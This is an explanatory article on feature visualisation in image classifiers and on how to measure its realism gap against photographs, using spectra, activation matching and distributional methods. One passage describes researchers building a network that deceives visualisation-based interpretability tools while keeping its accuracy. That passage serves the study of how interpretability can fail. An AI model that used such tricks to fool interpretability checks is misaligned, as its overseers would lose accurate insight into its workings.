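# Measuring the realism gap between feature visualisations and natural images

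## What feature visualisations are and how they differ from photographs

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that shows what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. A program makes it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the chosen part of the network responds strongly. The result often contains recognisable pieces of things (fur, eyes, the spots of a ladybird), but hardly anyone would mistake it for a photograph. In their survey of the methods, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) described a "large realism gap" between real images and the visualisations produced until then with hand-written corrections. The term covers any measured difference between visualisations and photographs, so a figure for the gap means little without the name of the measure.

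An alternative to feature visualisation is to collect the photographs that excite a network most, but these can be ambiguous. If part of a network responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. A feature visualisation, which a program builds from scratch, should in principle contain only what raises the response.

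### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. Training on labelled images sets the weights in those computations. Much of this literature uses networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used an edition with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

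A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. In a convolutional network, each layer applies small filters at every position in the image, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that researchers use "unit" for either a neuron or a channel. Here the word covers any neuron, channel, output or direction (a weighted combination of neurons) whose response somebody wants to study. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

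The patterns that activate a unit depend a good deal on how deep it is in the network. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) visualised the channels of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The early layers produced edges and oriented stripes, the middle layers honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the late layers textures like fur and eyes.

The last layer holds one unit per class. Its activation is the logit, the raw score for the class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. Most visualisations of a class maximise the logit because a program that maximises the probability can succeed by removing evidence for other classes. For example, if three classes have logits of 5, 4 and 4, the leading class has a probability of about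 58%. Lowering the other two logits to 0 raises that probability to about 99% without changing the leading logit. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got poorer pictures.

That explanation may be incomplete. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also found that logits worked better in practice, but suggested that softmax might be harder to optimise through. Logits also have a drawback. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image with a high "hartebeest" logit will probably have a high "impala" logit too, because the animals look alike, so the image may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

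### Activation maximisation

The procedure behind nearly all of these images is activation maximisation. In its common form it looks for

x* = argmax s(x) − λR(x)

where x is an image, s(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and argmax means "the image for which the expression is largest". R(x) is a regulariser, a hand-written penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some rule, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme intensities. Another common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle.

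Nobody can check every possible image, and s(x) has many local peaks, so the program climbs from wherever it happens to start:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and compute s(x) − λR(x).
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast that quantity would rise if the pixel's value increased slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
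5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation reaches a target or the allotted steps run out.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε(∂s/∂x − λ∂R/∂x), where ε is the step size. Each round changes the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of gradient to change the weights.

Some regularisers do not appear in the formula as a term R(x). At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the unit only at one exact alignment therefore gains little. They also adjusted the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which limits fine-grained noise.

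### From noise to recognisable parts

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with handwritten digits and with patches of natural images only 12 pixels wide, and they held each image at the average overall intensity of the dataset. For a given unit, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern. The patterns looked more like parts of images than like training examples, and Erhan and colleagues suggested that a part may more accurately show what a single unit does.

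Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that people could not recognise but that the ImageNet classifier AlexNet assigned to familiar classes with near certainty. They produced most of these "fooling" images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise a class's probability. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the images resembled television static, and AlexNet's confidence passed 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. When it evolved regular patterns, the median confidence across classes reached 88%, close to the figure for real photographs. Gradient ascent, the climbing procedure described above, reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable.

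The patterned images shared some features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and the network's confidence often fell slightly when Nguyen and colleagues deleted the extra copies. An image could score well with only the features that set its class apart from other classes, without the rest of the object.

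Without a regulariser, activation maximisation tends to produce high-frequency noise. The 2019 survey gives an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, though it looks like coloured static to a person. Regularisers remove much of the static, but the image then shows several shiny green segments scattered across the frame, with no single whole pepper and no setting such as a kitchen table. Colours also tend to be unnatural. Nguyen and colleagues note that most of these regularisers match only the local statistics of photographs.

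The type of network also affects how feature visualisations look. When Zhu and Cangelosi visualised class outputs, MobileNet produced clusters of repeated ladybirds and butterflies. A vision transformer, which relates all regions of the image to one another from the first layer, produced diffuse pictures without clear boundaries.

In 2017 Olah and colleagues arranged the existing regularisation techniques on a range from no regularisation to searching among real photographs, and their own recipe became a standard one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses it, after noting that optimising without regularisation produces high-frequency artefacts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still cites fooling inputs, an older problem, as the reason the search needs constraints.

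### Visualising directions in place of neurons

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1, that responded to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. No single picture can sum up such a unit, and Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network learns to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons (summarised in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026).

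A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second, small model that learns to describe the activations of one layer with few active parts. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on vision transformers, a vector a of activations becomes a longer list of numbers,

f(a) = ReLU(W₁(a − b₂) + b₁)

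where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a second step rebuilds the original as â = W₂f(a) + b₂. Training chooses the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that â stays close to a while most entries of f(a) are zero. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the layer's activations, and that direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. One might stand for blue plumage. Stevens and colleagues worked with as many as 24,576 of them for a single layer.

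Each entry of f(a) is a number that depends on the image, so it can replace s(x) in the formula. *SALVE* (2025) makes this substitution, penalises pixel size and total variation, and applies random transformations at each step. Stevens and colleagues prefer to illustrate their features with real photographs, arguing that synthetic images can be unrealistic or misleading.

Whether vision networks need sparse autoencoders is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1 and attributed its muddled late layers to architectural faults and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report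 that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they studied language models, so this is only indirect evidence about vision. Activation maximisation works the same way in either case. However, a sparse autoencoder puts a second trained model between the image and the activation being maximised, and its reconstruction is never exact, so a visualisation of one of its features may reflect the autoencoder's errors as well as the network.

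### Three things "realistic" can mean

People who call a visualisation realistic may mean that it looks like a photograph. This claim concerns only the image, so one can test it without running the network under study.

Calling a visualisation realistic may instead mean that the network processes it like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by reasoning that if photographs of cats excite units for paws and whiskers on the way to the "cat" output, a good visualisation of that output should excite much the same units. Visualisations of InceptionV1's class outputs mostly failed to do so. Through the first two thirds of the layers, they produced activations about as different from those of their own class's photographs as photographs of unrelated classes did.

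Or they may mean that a person can correctly infer from the image what the unit responds to. Visualisations have had modest success at this. Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to make sense of them, and *Probing the Probes* says its own visualisations show exaggerated features that clearly relate to the target concept but can be hard to interpret.

An image can easily have one of these properties without the others. If a photograph of a school bus is altered very slightly in the right way, a network may label it an ostrich. The altered image still looks like a photograph, but the network no longer processes it like the original. The bird on the branch is a photograph, so it looks like one and the network processes it like one, but it still leaves the viewer unsure what the unit responds to. The evolved starfish doesn't look like a photograph, yet a viewer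 who knows the label can see which colours probably produced the score. A tidy visualisation can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of visualisations, together with photographs, pointed to fur texture, and one of the photographs that excited the unit was of a spoon.

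Activation maximisation constrains only the activation of the chosen unit. Many images can give that unit the same high activation but differ in appearance, in the activations they cause in earlier layers, and in what a viewer infers from them.

### Realism and faithfulness

Faithfulness, a separate goal from realism, is the extent to which a visualisation reflects the network under study rather than the method that made the image. Olah and colleagues describe a tension between the two goals. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but produces images unlike the inputs the network receives in use. Strong regularisation produces realistic images, but they may contain things the unit does not respond to.

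Researchers disagree about how much regularisation threatens the faithfulness of a visualisation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, count hand-written penalties and random transformations as faithful because they involve no model besides the one under study. They object only to generative priors, which are models trained to produce realistic images, arguing that nobody can separate the prior's contribution from that of the model under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* is stricter and warns that hand-designed regularisers may also bring in outside biases. This stricter view seems right, since a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses genuine edges along with noise, whatever the unit responds to. But that bias is simple enough for a reader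 to allow for, unlike a generator's.

Removing the regulariser does not guarantee a faithful account of the unit either. The network's gradients shaped every pixel of the static it classifies as "bell pepper", so the image does reflect the network, but it shows the unit at an extreme that no photograph reaches. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of a neural network, the images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation do not determine how the unit behaves on other images. Conversely, suppose a unit responds to feathers and a generator trained on photographs produces a whole bird, a branch and a blurred garden. The picture would score very well on appearance, but most of it would have nothing to do with the unit.

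## Choosing the photographs and matching the activation

Measuring the gap for a unit requires first choosing which photographs represent realistic images and at what activation to compare them with the visualisations. Different choices can give different results for the same visualisations.

### Class units and hidden units

Class outputs are the easiest units to find photographs for, because ImageNet's photographs are labelled by class. Geirhos and colleagues used only class outputs in their layer-by-layer comparison, since researchers know in advance what such a unit should respond to. They still had to discard photographs the network did not recognise, arguing that the "cat" unit is not selective for a photograph of a cat that the network fails to recognise. InceptionV1 correctly classifies about 69% of ImageNet's validation photographs (a set kept out of training), so this rule would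 remove roughly three in ten across all classes. The remaining photographs are easier to classify and probably resemble one another more than the photographs in the whole class do.

A hidden unit, one in any earlier layer, has no label, so researchers have to run the network on a large collection of photographs to see which ones excite the unit. The reference set therefore depends on the network under study. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, did this for channels of InceptionV1. They resized each of the 50,000 validation photographs, cropped it to the central 224 × 224 pixels, averaged the channel's activation over all positions in the grid, and sorted the photographs by that average. Their strongly activating photographs came from the top 110, about 0.2% of the collection.

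Averaging a channel's outputs over all positions favours images that repeat a pattern across the frame. Suppose a channel has a 16 × 16 grid of outputs. A photograph with one matching patch might produce 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else, which averages to 0.04. A visualisation that repeats the pattern across the whole frame could produce 10 at all 256 positions and average 10. The visualisation's average is then 256 times the photograph's, although their maximums are equal. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou and colleagues combine 30% of the maximum with 70% of the average of the positive values, which they found more stable than the maximum alone. A comparison has to use the same summary for both kinds of image.

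### Random photographs, top-activating photographs and crops

For a class output, the obvious reference set is a random sample of photographs from the class. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used such a sample to guide a new visualisation method. These photographs also include whatever tends to surround the object, such as the kitchen table under a bell pepper. A visualisation that shows only the part the unit responds to will differ from them even if it renders that part perfectly, so the missing context will add to the measured gap.

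Top-activating photographs are less varied, but they still include the context around the feature. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit for birds' beaks. The photographs that activate it most will often show grass, which a faithful visualisation would leave out.

For hidden units, they cut the training photographs into patches, score each patch by the unit's average activation, and keep the highest-scoring patches, with at most one from each photograph. This removes much of the background. But the patches are only 64 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 pixels blurs them, so they are a poor standard for fine detail.

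Mistakes in the set can make the visualisations less recognisable. One experiment in the supplement to *VITAL* added 20 photographs from outside the class to the guiding set. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then assigned 47% of the visualisations to the right class, down from 67%.

The source of the photographs may matter less. Geirhos and colleagues repeated their comparison using baselines from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

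### Why the activation has to match

Borowski and colleagues found that visualisations almost always excited InceptionV1's channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues used such a gap to build a deceptive network. They added a component to one layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The component stays at zero for all activation levels that photographs reach and switches on above them. The visualisations of all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

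An unmatched comparison therefore mixes two differences, because the visualisation is less natural than the photographs and also excites the unit more. The difference in activation would separate even two sets of natural images, since photographs full of feathers look different from photographs with hardly any. Zhou and colleagues measured something close to this with an image generator trained on ImageNet. For one feature, they generated sets of images with mean activations of about 6, 10 and 16, and compared each set with ordinary output from the same generator. The kernel Inception distance, one of several measures of the difference between sets of images, was 30, 49 and 65 respectively, compared with 0.3 between two sets of ordinary output.

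Photographs usually cannot reach the activation of an unrestricted visualisation, so the visualisation's activation has to be lowered to match theirs. One way is to stop the optimisation when the activation s(x) reaches a target t, such as the average activation of the reference photographs. Another is to maximise −(s(x) − t)² instead of s(x), which penalises overshooting as well as falling short. Zhou and colleagues studied features of DINOv3, a large vision network, and set the target for each feature from its four most activating ImageNet photographs. They then tuned the three visualisation methods they were comparing to come close to that target. Over 100 randomly chosen features, the methods' average activations were between 15.3 and 16.5.

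Matching the activation does not remove the gap. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early enough to match the photographs' activation, the images did not look more natural. In the DINOv3 comparison, images made with MACO, Fel and colleagues' method, still often contained high-frequency artefacts at matched activation. Excess activation can therefore explain only part of the difference.

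Visualisations do not always produce higher activations than photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that the two ranges of activation were closer in a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors), and that certain photographs activated some units slightly more than the visualisations did.

The supplement to *VITAL* reports a more surprising result for 90 hidden units of ResNet-50. Visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues activated the unit more than a photograph did in only about 31% of pairs, and those made with MACO did so in 26%. The photographs were the 50 that most activated each unit, which is about the hardest test available, and random photographs would probably have activated the units less than the visualisations did. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Geirhos and colleagues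 found in the same type of network. Differences in layers and settings may explain the discrepancy. Measuring the activations for each unit is safer than assuming that the visualisation's is higher.

### Why maximisation leaves the natural distribution

*Probing the Probes* points out that activation maximisation, unlike a search through photographs, can produce arbitrary images. The optimisation moves towards a less natural image whenever that image scores slightly higher.

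The regulariser, which is meant to prevent this, can be interpreted probabilistically. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a density proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), where exp(−λR(x)) stands in for the distribution of natural images. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) interpreted the penalty on squared pixel values this way. That penalty corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the average image, and at each step it moves the picture slightly towards that average.

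Even if a regulariser R were perfect, so that exp(−λR(x)) was exactly the distribution of photographs, the visualisation could still look unlike any photograph, because in high dimensions the most probable point can be very far from a typical sample.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. If each is sampled independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the image is static. The most probable image has every value at zero, which would be a flat grey. A sampled image's distance from that point is the square root of the sum of 150,528 squares, each of which averages 1, so it is about √150,528 ≈ 388. More than 99% of sampled images lie at a distance between 386 and 390. The probability that an image lies less than half as far out is at most exp(−9d/64), where d is the number of dimensions, which here is below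 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰⁰. Density is highest at the centre, but there is so little space nearby that sampled images almost never fall there. The region that contains nearly all of them is called the typical set.

Matching the activation does not solve this problem. Suppose a unit's activation is s(x) = w·x, where w is a pattern of length 1. The most probable image with an activation of 2 is 2w, which shows only the pattern on flat grey and lies at a distance of 2 from the centre. A typical image with the same activation contains the pattern at the same strength plus static everywhere else, and lies about 388 from the centre.

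The figure of 388 does not apply directly to photographs because their neighbouring pixels are strongly related, unlike those of Gaussian static. But the argument still suggests why one optimised image may lack the incidental variety that every photograph has. It doesn't explain the opposite fault, the high-frequency noise of unregularised images.

Running the optimiser many times does not easily solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues show that runs that end close to the most probable point, with only small random errors, still miss nearly all of the typical set. The errors would have to be about as large as the typical distance from that point. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists another technique, starting from an average of real photographs. This may help the search, but an average of many photographs is blurry and untypical.

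### The closest distribution at a given activation

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a unit should be a distribution of images, not a single optimum. Let p be the distribution of natural images. They look for a distribution q whose images excite the unit to a required degree and otherwise stay as close to p as possible. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

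KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

To compute the KL divergence of q from p, draw images from q, take the logarithm of the ratio of each image's probability under q to its probability under p, and average the results. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if q can produce images that p cannot. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

The required degree of activation can be a hard limit, so that every image must have s(x) above some threshold m. The closest distribution is then p with everything below the threshold removed and the rest rescaled, at a cost of −log p(s > m). Zhou and colleagues prefer a softer requirement, that the mean activation reach a target m. The closest distribution is then

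q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images. This operation is known as exponential tilting. The constant β is zero if natural images already meet the target. Otherwise one raises β until the mean activation gets there.

The proof is short. Write q_β for the tilted distribution. For any other q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z(β).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, and any q that meets the target has E_q[s] ≥ m. The left side is therefore at least βm − log Z(β), and only q_β reaches this bound.

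Tilting changes the relative probability of images only according to their activation. If one photograph excites the unit by 1 more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of e^β. Photographs with equal activations keep the same relative probability, so among images with the same activation, ideal visualisations would be distributed exactly like photographs, and any remaining difference is a lack of realism.

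A one-dimensional example shows how far each requirement moves the distribution from p, measured by KL divergence. Let p be a standard Gaussian, let s(x) = x, and set the target mean at 2. Multiplying exp(−x²/2) by exp(βx) gives a Gaussian of the same width centred on β, so β = 2. Since log Z(β) = β²/2 = 2, the KL divergence is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2.0 nats. A threshold gives the same mean if it keeps only the values above about 1.57. These make up 5.8% of p, so the KL divergence is −log 0.058, or about 2.85 nats.

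In both solutions, the ratio of q to p depends on the image only through its activation. The same divergences between q and p therefore apply to any unit whose activations over photographs follow a bell curve, with the target measured in standard deviations above the mean. The divergences would be different for a unit that outputs zero for most photographs, though tilting would still give a smaller one than a threshold.

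Tilting has drawbacks too. In this example, a third of the tilted distribution lies below 1.57 and about 2% lies below 0, the natural average, so someone who looks at only a few tilted images may well see one that barely excites the unit. Zhou and colleagues also concede that staying close to natural images can hide evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on two-dimensional points instead of images. The points came from four equal clusters centred on (±2, ±2), and the activation depended only on a point's direction, ranging from 0 towards the upper right to 8 towards the lower left. They set the threshold and the tilt to give the same mean activations, then measured the results by total variation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

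| Target mean activation | Distance from p: threshold | Distance from p: tilting | Change when the target rises by 0.08: threshold | Change when the target rises by 0.08: tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The theory guarantees that tilting does at least as well on KL divergence, so the distances from p mainly show how large its advantage is on another scale, and that advantage is moderate.

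A further experiment on the same clusters compared three ways of producing the points: picking the highest-scoring ones from a finite pool, optimising with a regulariser, and sampling with a diffusion model. The diffusion sampler stayed closest to p at every target, but the set-up favoured it. The sampler used an exact formula for the clusters, which nobody has for photographs, and the regulariser only gave higher scores to points higher up the plane, which has little to do with where the clusters are.

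### Top-activating photographs as a reference

Taking the k most activating photographs is equivalent to setting a threshold at the activation of the weakest one. Zhou and colleagues object that many of the photographs above a threshold only just pass it. In the bell-curve example, 34% of the values above 1.57 lie within 0.2 of it, compared with 11% of the tilted values above 1.57. The effect was small in the experiment with clusters. At a target of 5, about 1% of points lay within 0.05 of the threshold with either method. At a target of 7, the shares were 1.9% with thresholding and 0.8% with tilting.

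They also object that the set is unstable. If the target mean in the bell-curve example rises from 2 to 2.1, the distribution above the threshold shifts by about 0.21 in total variation, and the tilted one by 0.04. The KL divergence from the old set to the new one is infinite however small the rise, because the old set contains images that the new one excludes. In practice, changing the cut-off slightly can swap out several of the photographs and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

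The content of the photographs can also change with the activation. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing activations. The images at lower levels showed green court surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. Those at higher levels always showed a conspicuous tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A reference set drawn only from the highest activations would make the feature seem to be only about balls. This is a single case, but Borowski and colleagues mention a similar criticism of visualisations, that an image made to maximise the activation may never show a pattern that produces 70% of the maximum.

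How much these objections matter depends on the purpose. If the visualisations' activations are at the top of the natural range, the top-activating photographs are the right comparison, and their nearly equal activations even help. These photographs are a poor choice for representing everything the unit responds to.

An alternative is to keep the whole collection and weight each photograph by exp(βs(x)), which avoids the cut-off. But Zhou and colleagues show that, in a finite collection, the weight shifts to the most activating photographs as β grows, until the top one has nearly all of it. For bell-curve activations, n weighted photographs are equivalent to roughly n·exp(−β²) equally weighted ones. A collection of 50,000 is then equivalent to about 900 photographs at a target of 2 standard deviations above the mean, about six at 3, and effectively one at 4. Higher targets require a much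 larger collection or a way to generate new images, and Zhou and colleagues chose the latter, using a diffusion model.

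## Comparing frequency spectra

One way to measure the realism gap is to compare how much coarse and fine detail visualisations and natural images contain, regardless of what they depict. This method needs no second network or human judges, and it directly measures the high-frequency noise that degrades unregularised visualisations.

### Magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. For a square greyscale image N pixels wide, with brightness x(a, b) at column a and row b,

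F(u, v) = Σ x(a, b) exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The wave (u, v) has u cycles across the image and v cycles down it, and its frequency is f = √(u² + v²). Each F(u, v) is a complex number, r·exp(iφ). The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ is its position, which determines where the light stripes fall. Adding all the waves back together (the inverse transform, F⁻¹) recovers the image exactly.

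A blurred background consists mostly of low-frequency waves, while fur and sharp edges also contain high-frequency ones. In most natural scenes, the magnitude falls with frequency f according to a power law, which *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* describes as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The magnitude is roughly proportional to 1/f, so a wave with 50 cycles is typically about a tenth as strong as one with 5. Some papers plot the power, which is the squared magnitude and falls roughly as 1/f², so the same photographs have a slope of about −2 instead of −1.

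The usual interpretation is that natural scenes have similar structure at every scale. The number of waves near frequency f grows in proportion to f, and each has power proportional to 1/f², so the total power between f and 2f is the same for every f, which fits this interpretation. Static has the same average power in every wave, so its slope is 0 and most of its power is in fine detail.

### From two sets of images to two curves

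A comparison of visualisations with photographs can go as follows:

1. Bring all images to the same size and convert them to greyscale.
2. Fade each image out towards its borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly, so a jump in brightness between the left and right borders would count as fine detail.
3. Compute the Fourier transform of each image and keep only the magnitudes.
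4. Average the magnitudes over the visualisations, and separately over the photographs.
5. For each frequency, average over all directions, which turns each two-dimensional spectrum into a curve.
6. Plot both curves on logarithmic axes and fit a line to each.

*Fixation-related potentials during a virtual navigation task*, a vision study, calculates a slope for single patches of a scene in nearly the same way. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) averages across 1,000 images. It studies attribution maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a network's decision, but the calculation is the same for visualisations. A slope nearer to zero means more fine detail. Curves with different shapes can have the same slope, so the curves are worth reporting too.

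The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because averaging the images before the transform would let light stripes in one image cancel dark stripes in another, and most of the fine detail would disappear. Resizing can also distort the result, since even a perfectly natural visualisation would seem too detailed next to enlarged patches of photographs.

### The excess in vision transformers

Fel and colleagues made this comparison for a vision transformer. They used the Fourier-based method of Olah and colleagues to make 10 visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then compared their average magnitudes with those of all ImageNet training photographs. The visualisations had far more energy at high frequencies. Fel and colleagues did not see this in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks.

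Their explanation is that the recipe's built-in preference for low frequencies stops working in very deep models. That is plausible, but a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth, so the comparison can't show that depth is the cause. They also show the excess only in a pair of pictures, without a slope or a ratio, and they maximised the logits without matching the activation to that of photographs. The finding is good evidence that this recipe produces unnatural spectra on this network, but we still don't know how large the excess is or how much of it would remain at matched activation.

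For hidden units, a high-frequency excess may not be a fault. In the first two layers of a vision transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi found channels whose visualisations were fine dots, lines and stripes, like woven fabric. If a channel responds to fine stripes, its visualisation should have more fine detail than the average photograph. The visualisation's spectrum is better compared with that of the patches that excite the channel most.

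### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Most hand-written regularisers are meant to lower the right-hand end of this curve. The total variation penalty does this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. If it sums absolute differences, a row of pixels that goes from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether the change is a sudden step or a gradual ramp, while a row that switches between 0 and 1 ten times adds 10. If it sums squared differences, a sudden step still adds 1 but a ramp over ten pixels adds only 0.1, so minimising the penalty favours softer edges.

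The squared version multiplies the power of each wave by a factor that grows roughly as f² and adds up the results. Interpreted as a probability distribution, this penalty describes random images whose power falls as 1/f², as in photographs. But activation maximisation searches for the most probable image at a given activation, not a typical one, so the visualisation does not inherit that spectrum.

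Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect, and *Feature Visualization* describes it as a penalty on each wave according to its frequency. If the gradient adds the same amount to two waves at every step, a coarse wave that loses 5% to each blur levels off at 20 times that amount, while a finer wave that loses half levels off at twice that amount. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better than blurring does.

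Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient consistently adds them.

Random shifts move the image by a few pixels before each step, so any pattern in the gradient that is tied to fixed positions in the network lands on a different part of the image each time. Moving a wave with a four-pixel period by two pixels swaps its light and dark stripes, so the contributions from the shifted and unshifted steps cancel. A wave with a 100-pixel period hardly changes under the same shift. Random scaling, rotation and cropping also suppress patterns that don't survive those changes. According to Fel and colleagues, deeper models need more and larger transformations, and on modern networks the older method fails however many are added.

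### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The Fourier-based recipe writes the image as x = F⁻¹(w·z), where z holds the numbers the program adjusts and w is a fixed weight for each wave, smaller at higher frequencies. With plain gradient ascent, the weight multiplies each change to the image twice, once in the gradient for z and again in the conversion back to an image. If w = 1/f, a wave with 50 cycles changes 100 times more slowly than one with 5 when the network's gradient is equally strong for both. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, which brings the factor closer to 10.

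The weights change the route the program takes, and so which peak of the activation it reaches, but every image remains reachable and the peaks stay where they were. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also regularises it. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is just slow. But the weights seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

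The weights are essential because, without them, plain gradient ascent on the waves takes the same path as gradient ascent on the pixels, apart from a constant factor in the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit optimisation in the frequency domain with suppressing noise, but the algorithm they print has no weights. Any improvement would have to come from the random transformations or from details that the printed algorithm omits.

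Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, favour low frequencies in another way. They build each image as a sum of images ranging from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, all enlarged to full size and optimised together. An r × r image can hold only waves with up to about r/2 cycles in each direction. If every size is present, a horizontal wave with 5 cycles can be present in about 215 of the 224 images, and one with 100 cycles in only about 25, so the coarse wave grows much faster during optimisation. They also add pixel noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels, and report a power spectrum with a slope of about −2.

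They did not impose that slope directly, so the match is more informative than one forced by a constraint. However, they were matching images to text descriptions with CLIP, not maximising single units, and they show the spectrum as an illustration, not as an average over thousands of images. The multiple sizes did matter for appearance, since results made with shifts, noise and three CLIP models but no smaller images had some structure but were still incoherent. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique, with 8 × 8 as the smallest size, to study models that process both images and text.

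### MACO

MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, goes further and takes the magnitudes out of the optimiser's hands altogether. Fel and colleagues define the visualisation as F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ*)), where

φ* = argmax E[s(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))].

Here r is the average magnitude spectrum of a set of photographs, s is the unit's activation, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The steps are:

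1. Compute r once by averaging the magnitudes of ImageNet photographs.
2. Choose random phases φ.
3. Combine r and φ and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel. Then cut out a random part, covering about 25% of the image on average, and resize it.
5. Run the network and compute how the activation would change with each phase.
6. Adjust the phases, leave r alone, and return to step 3. Fel and colleagues use 256 steps.

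This halves the number of quantities to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty. It also uses two transformations, down from ten in their version of the older recipe. At the end, they add a transparency mask to hide areas where gradients were weak during optimisation.

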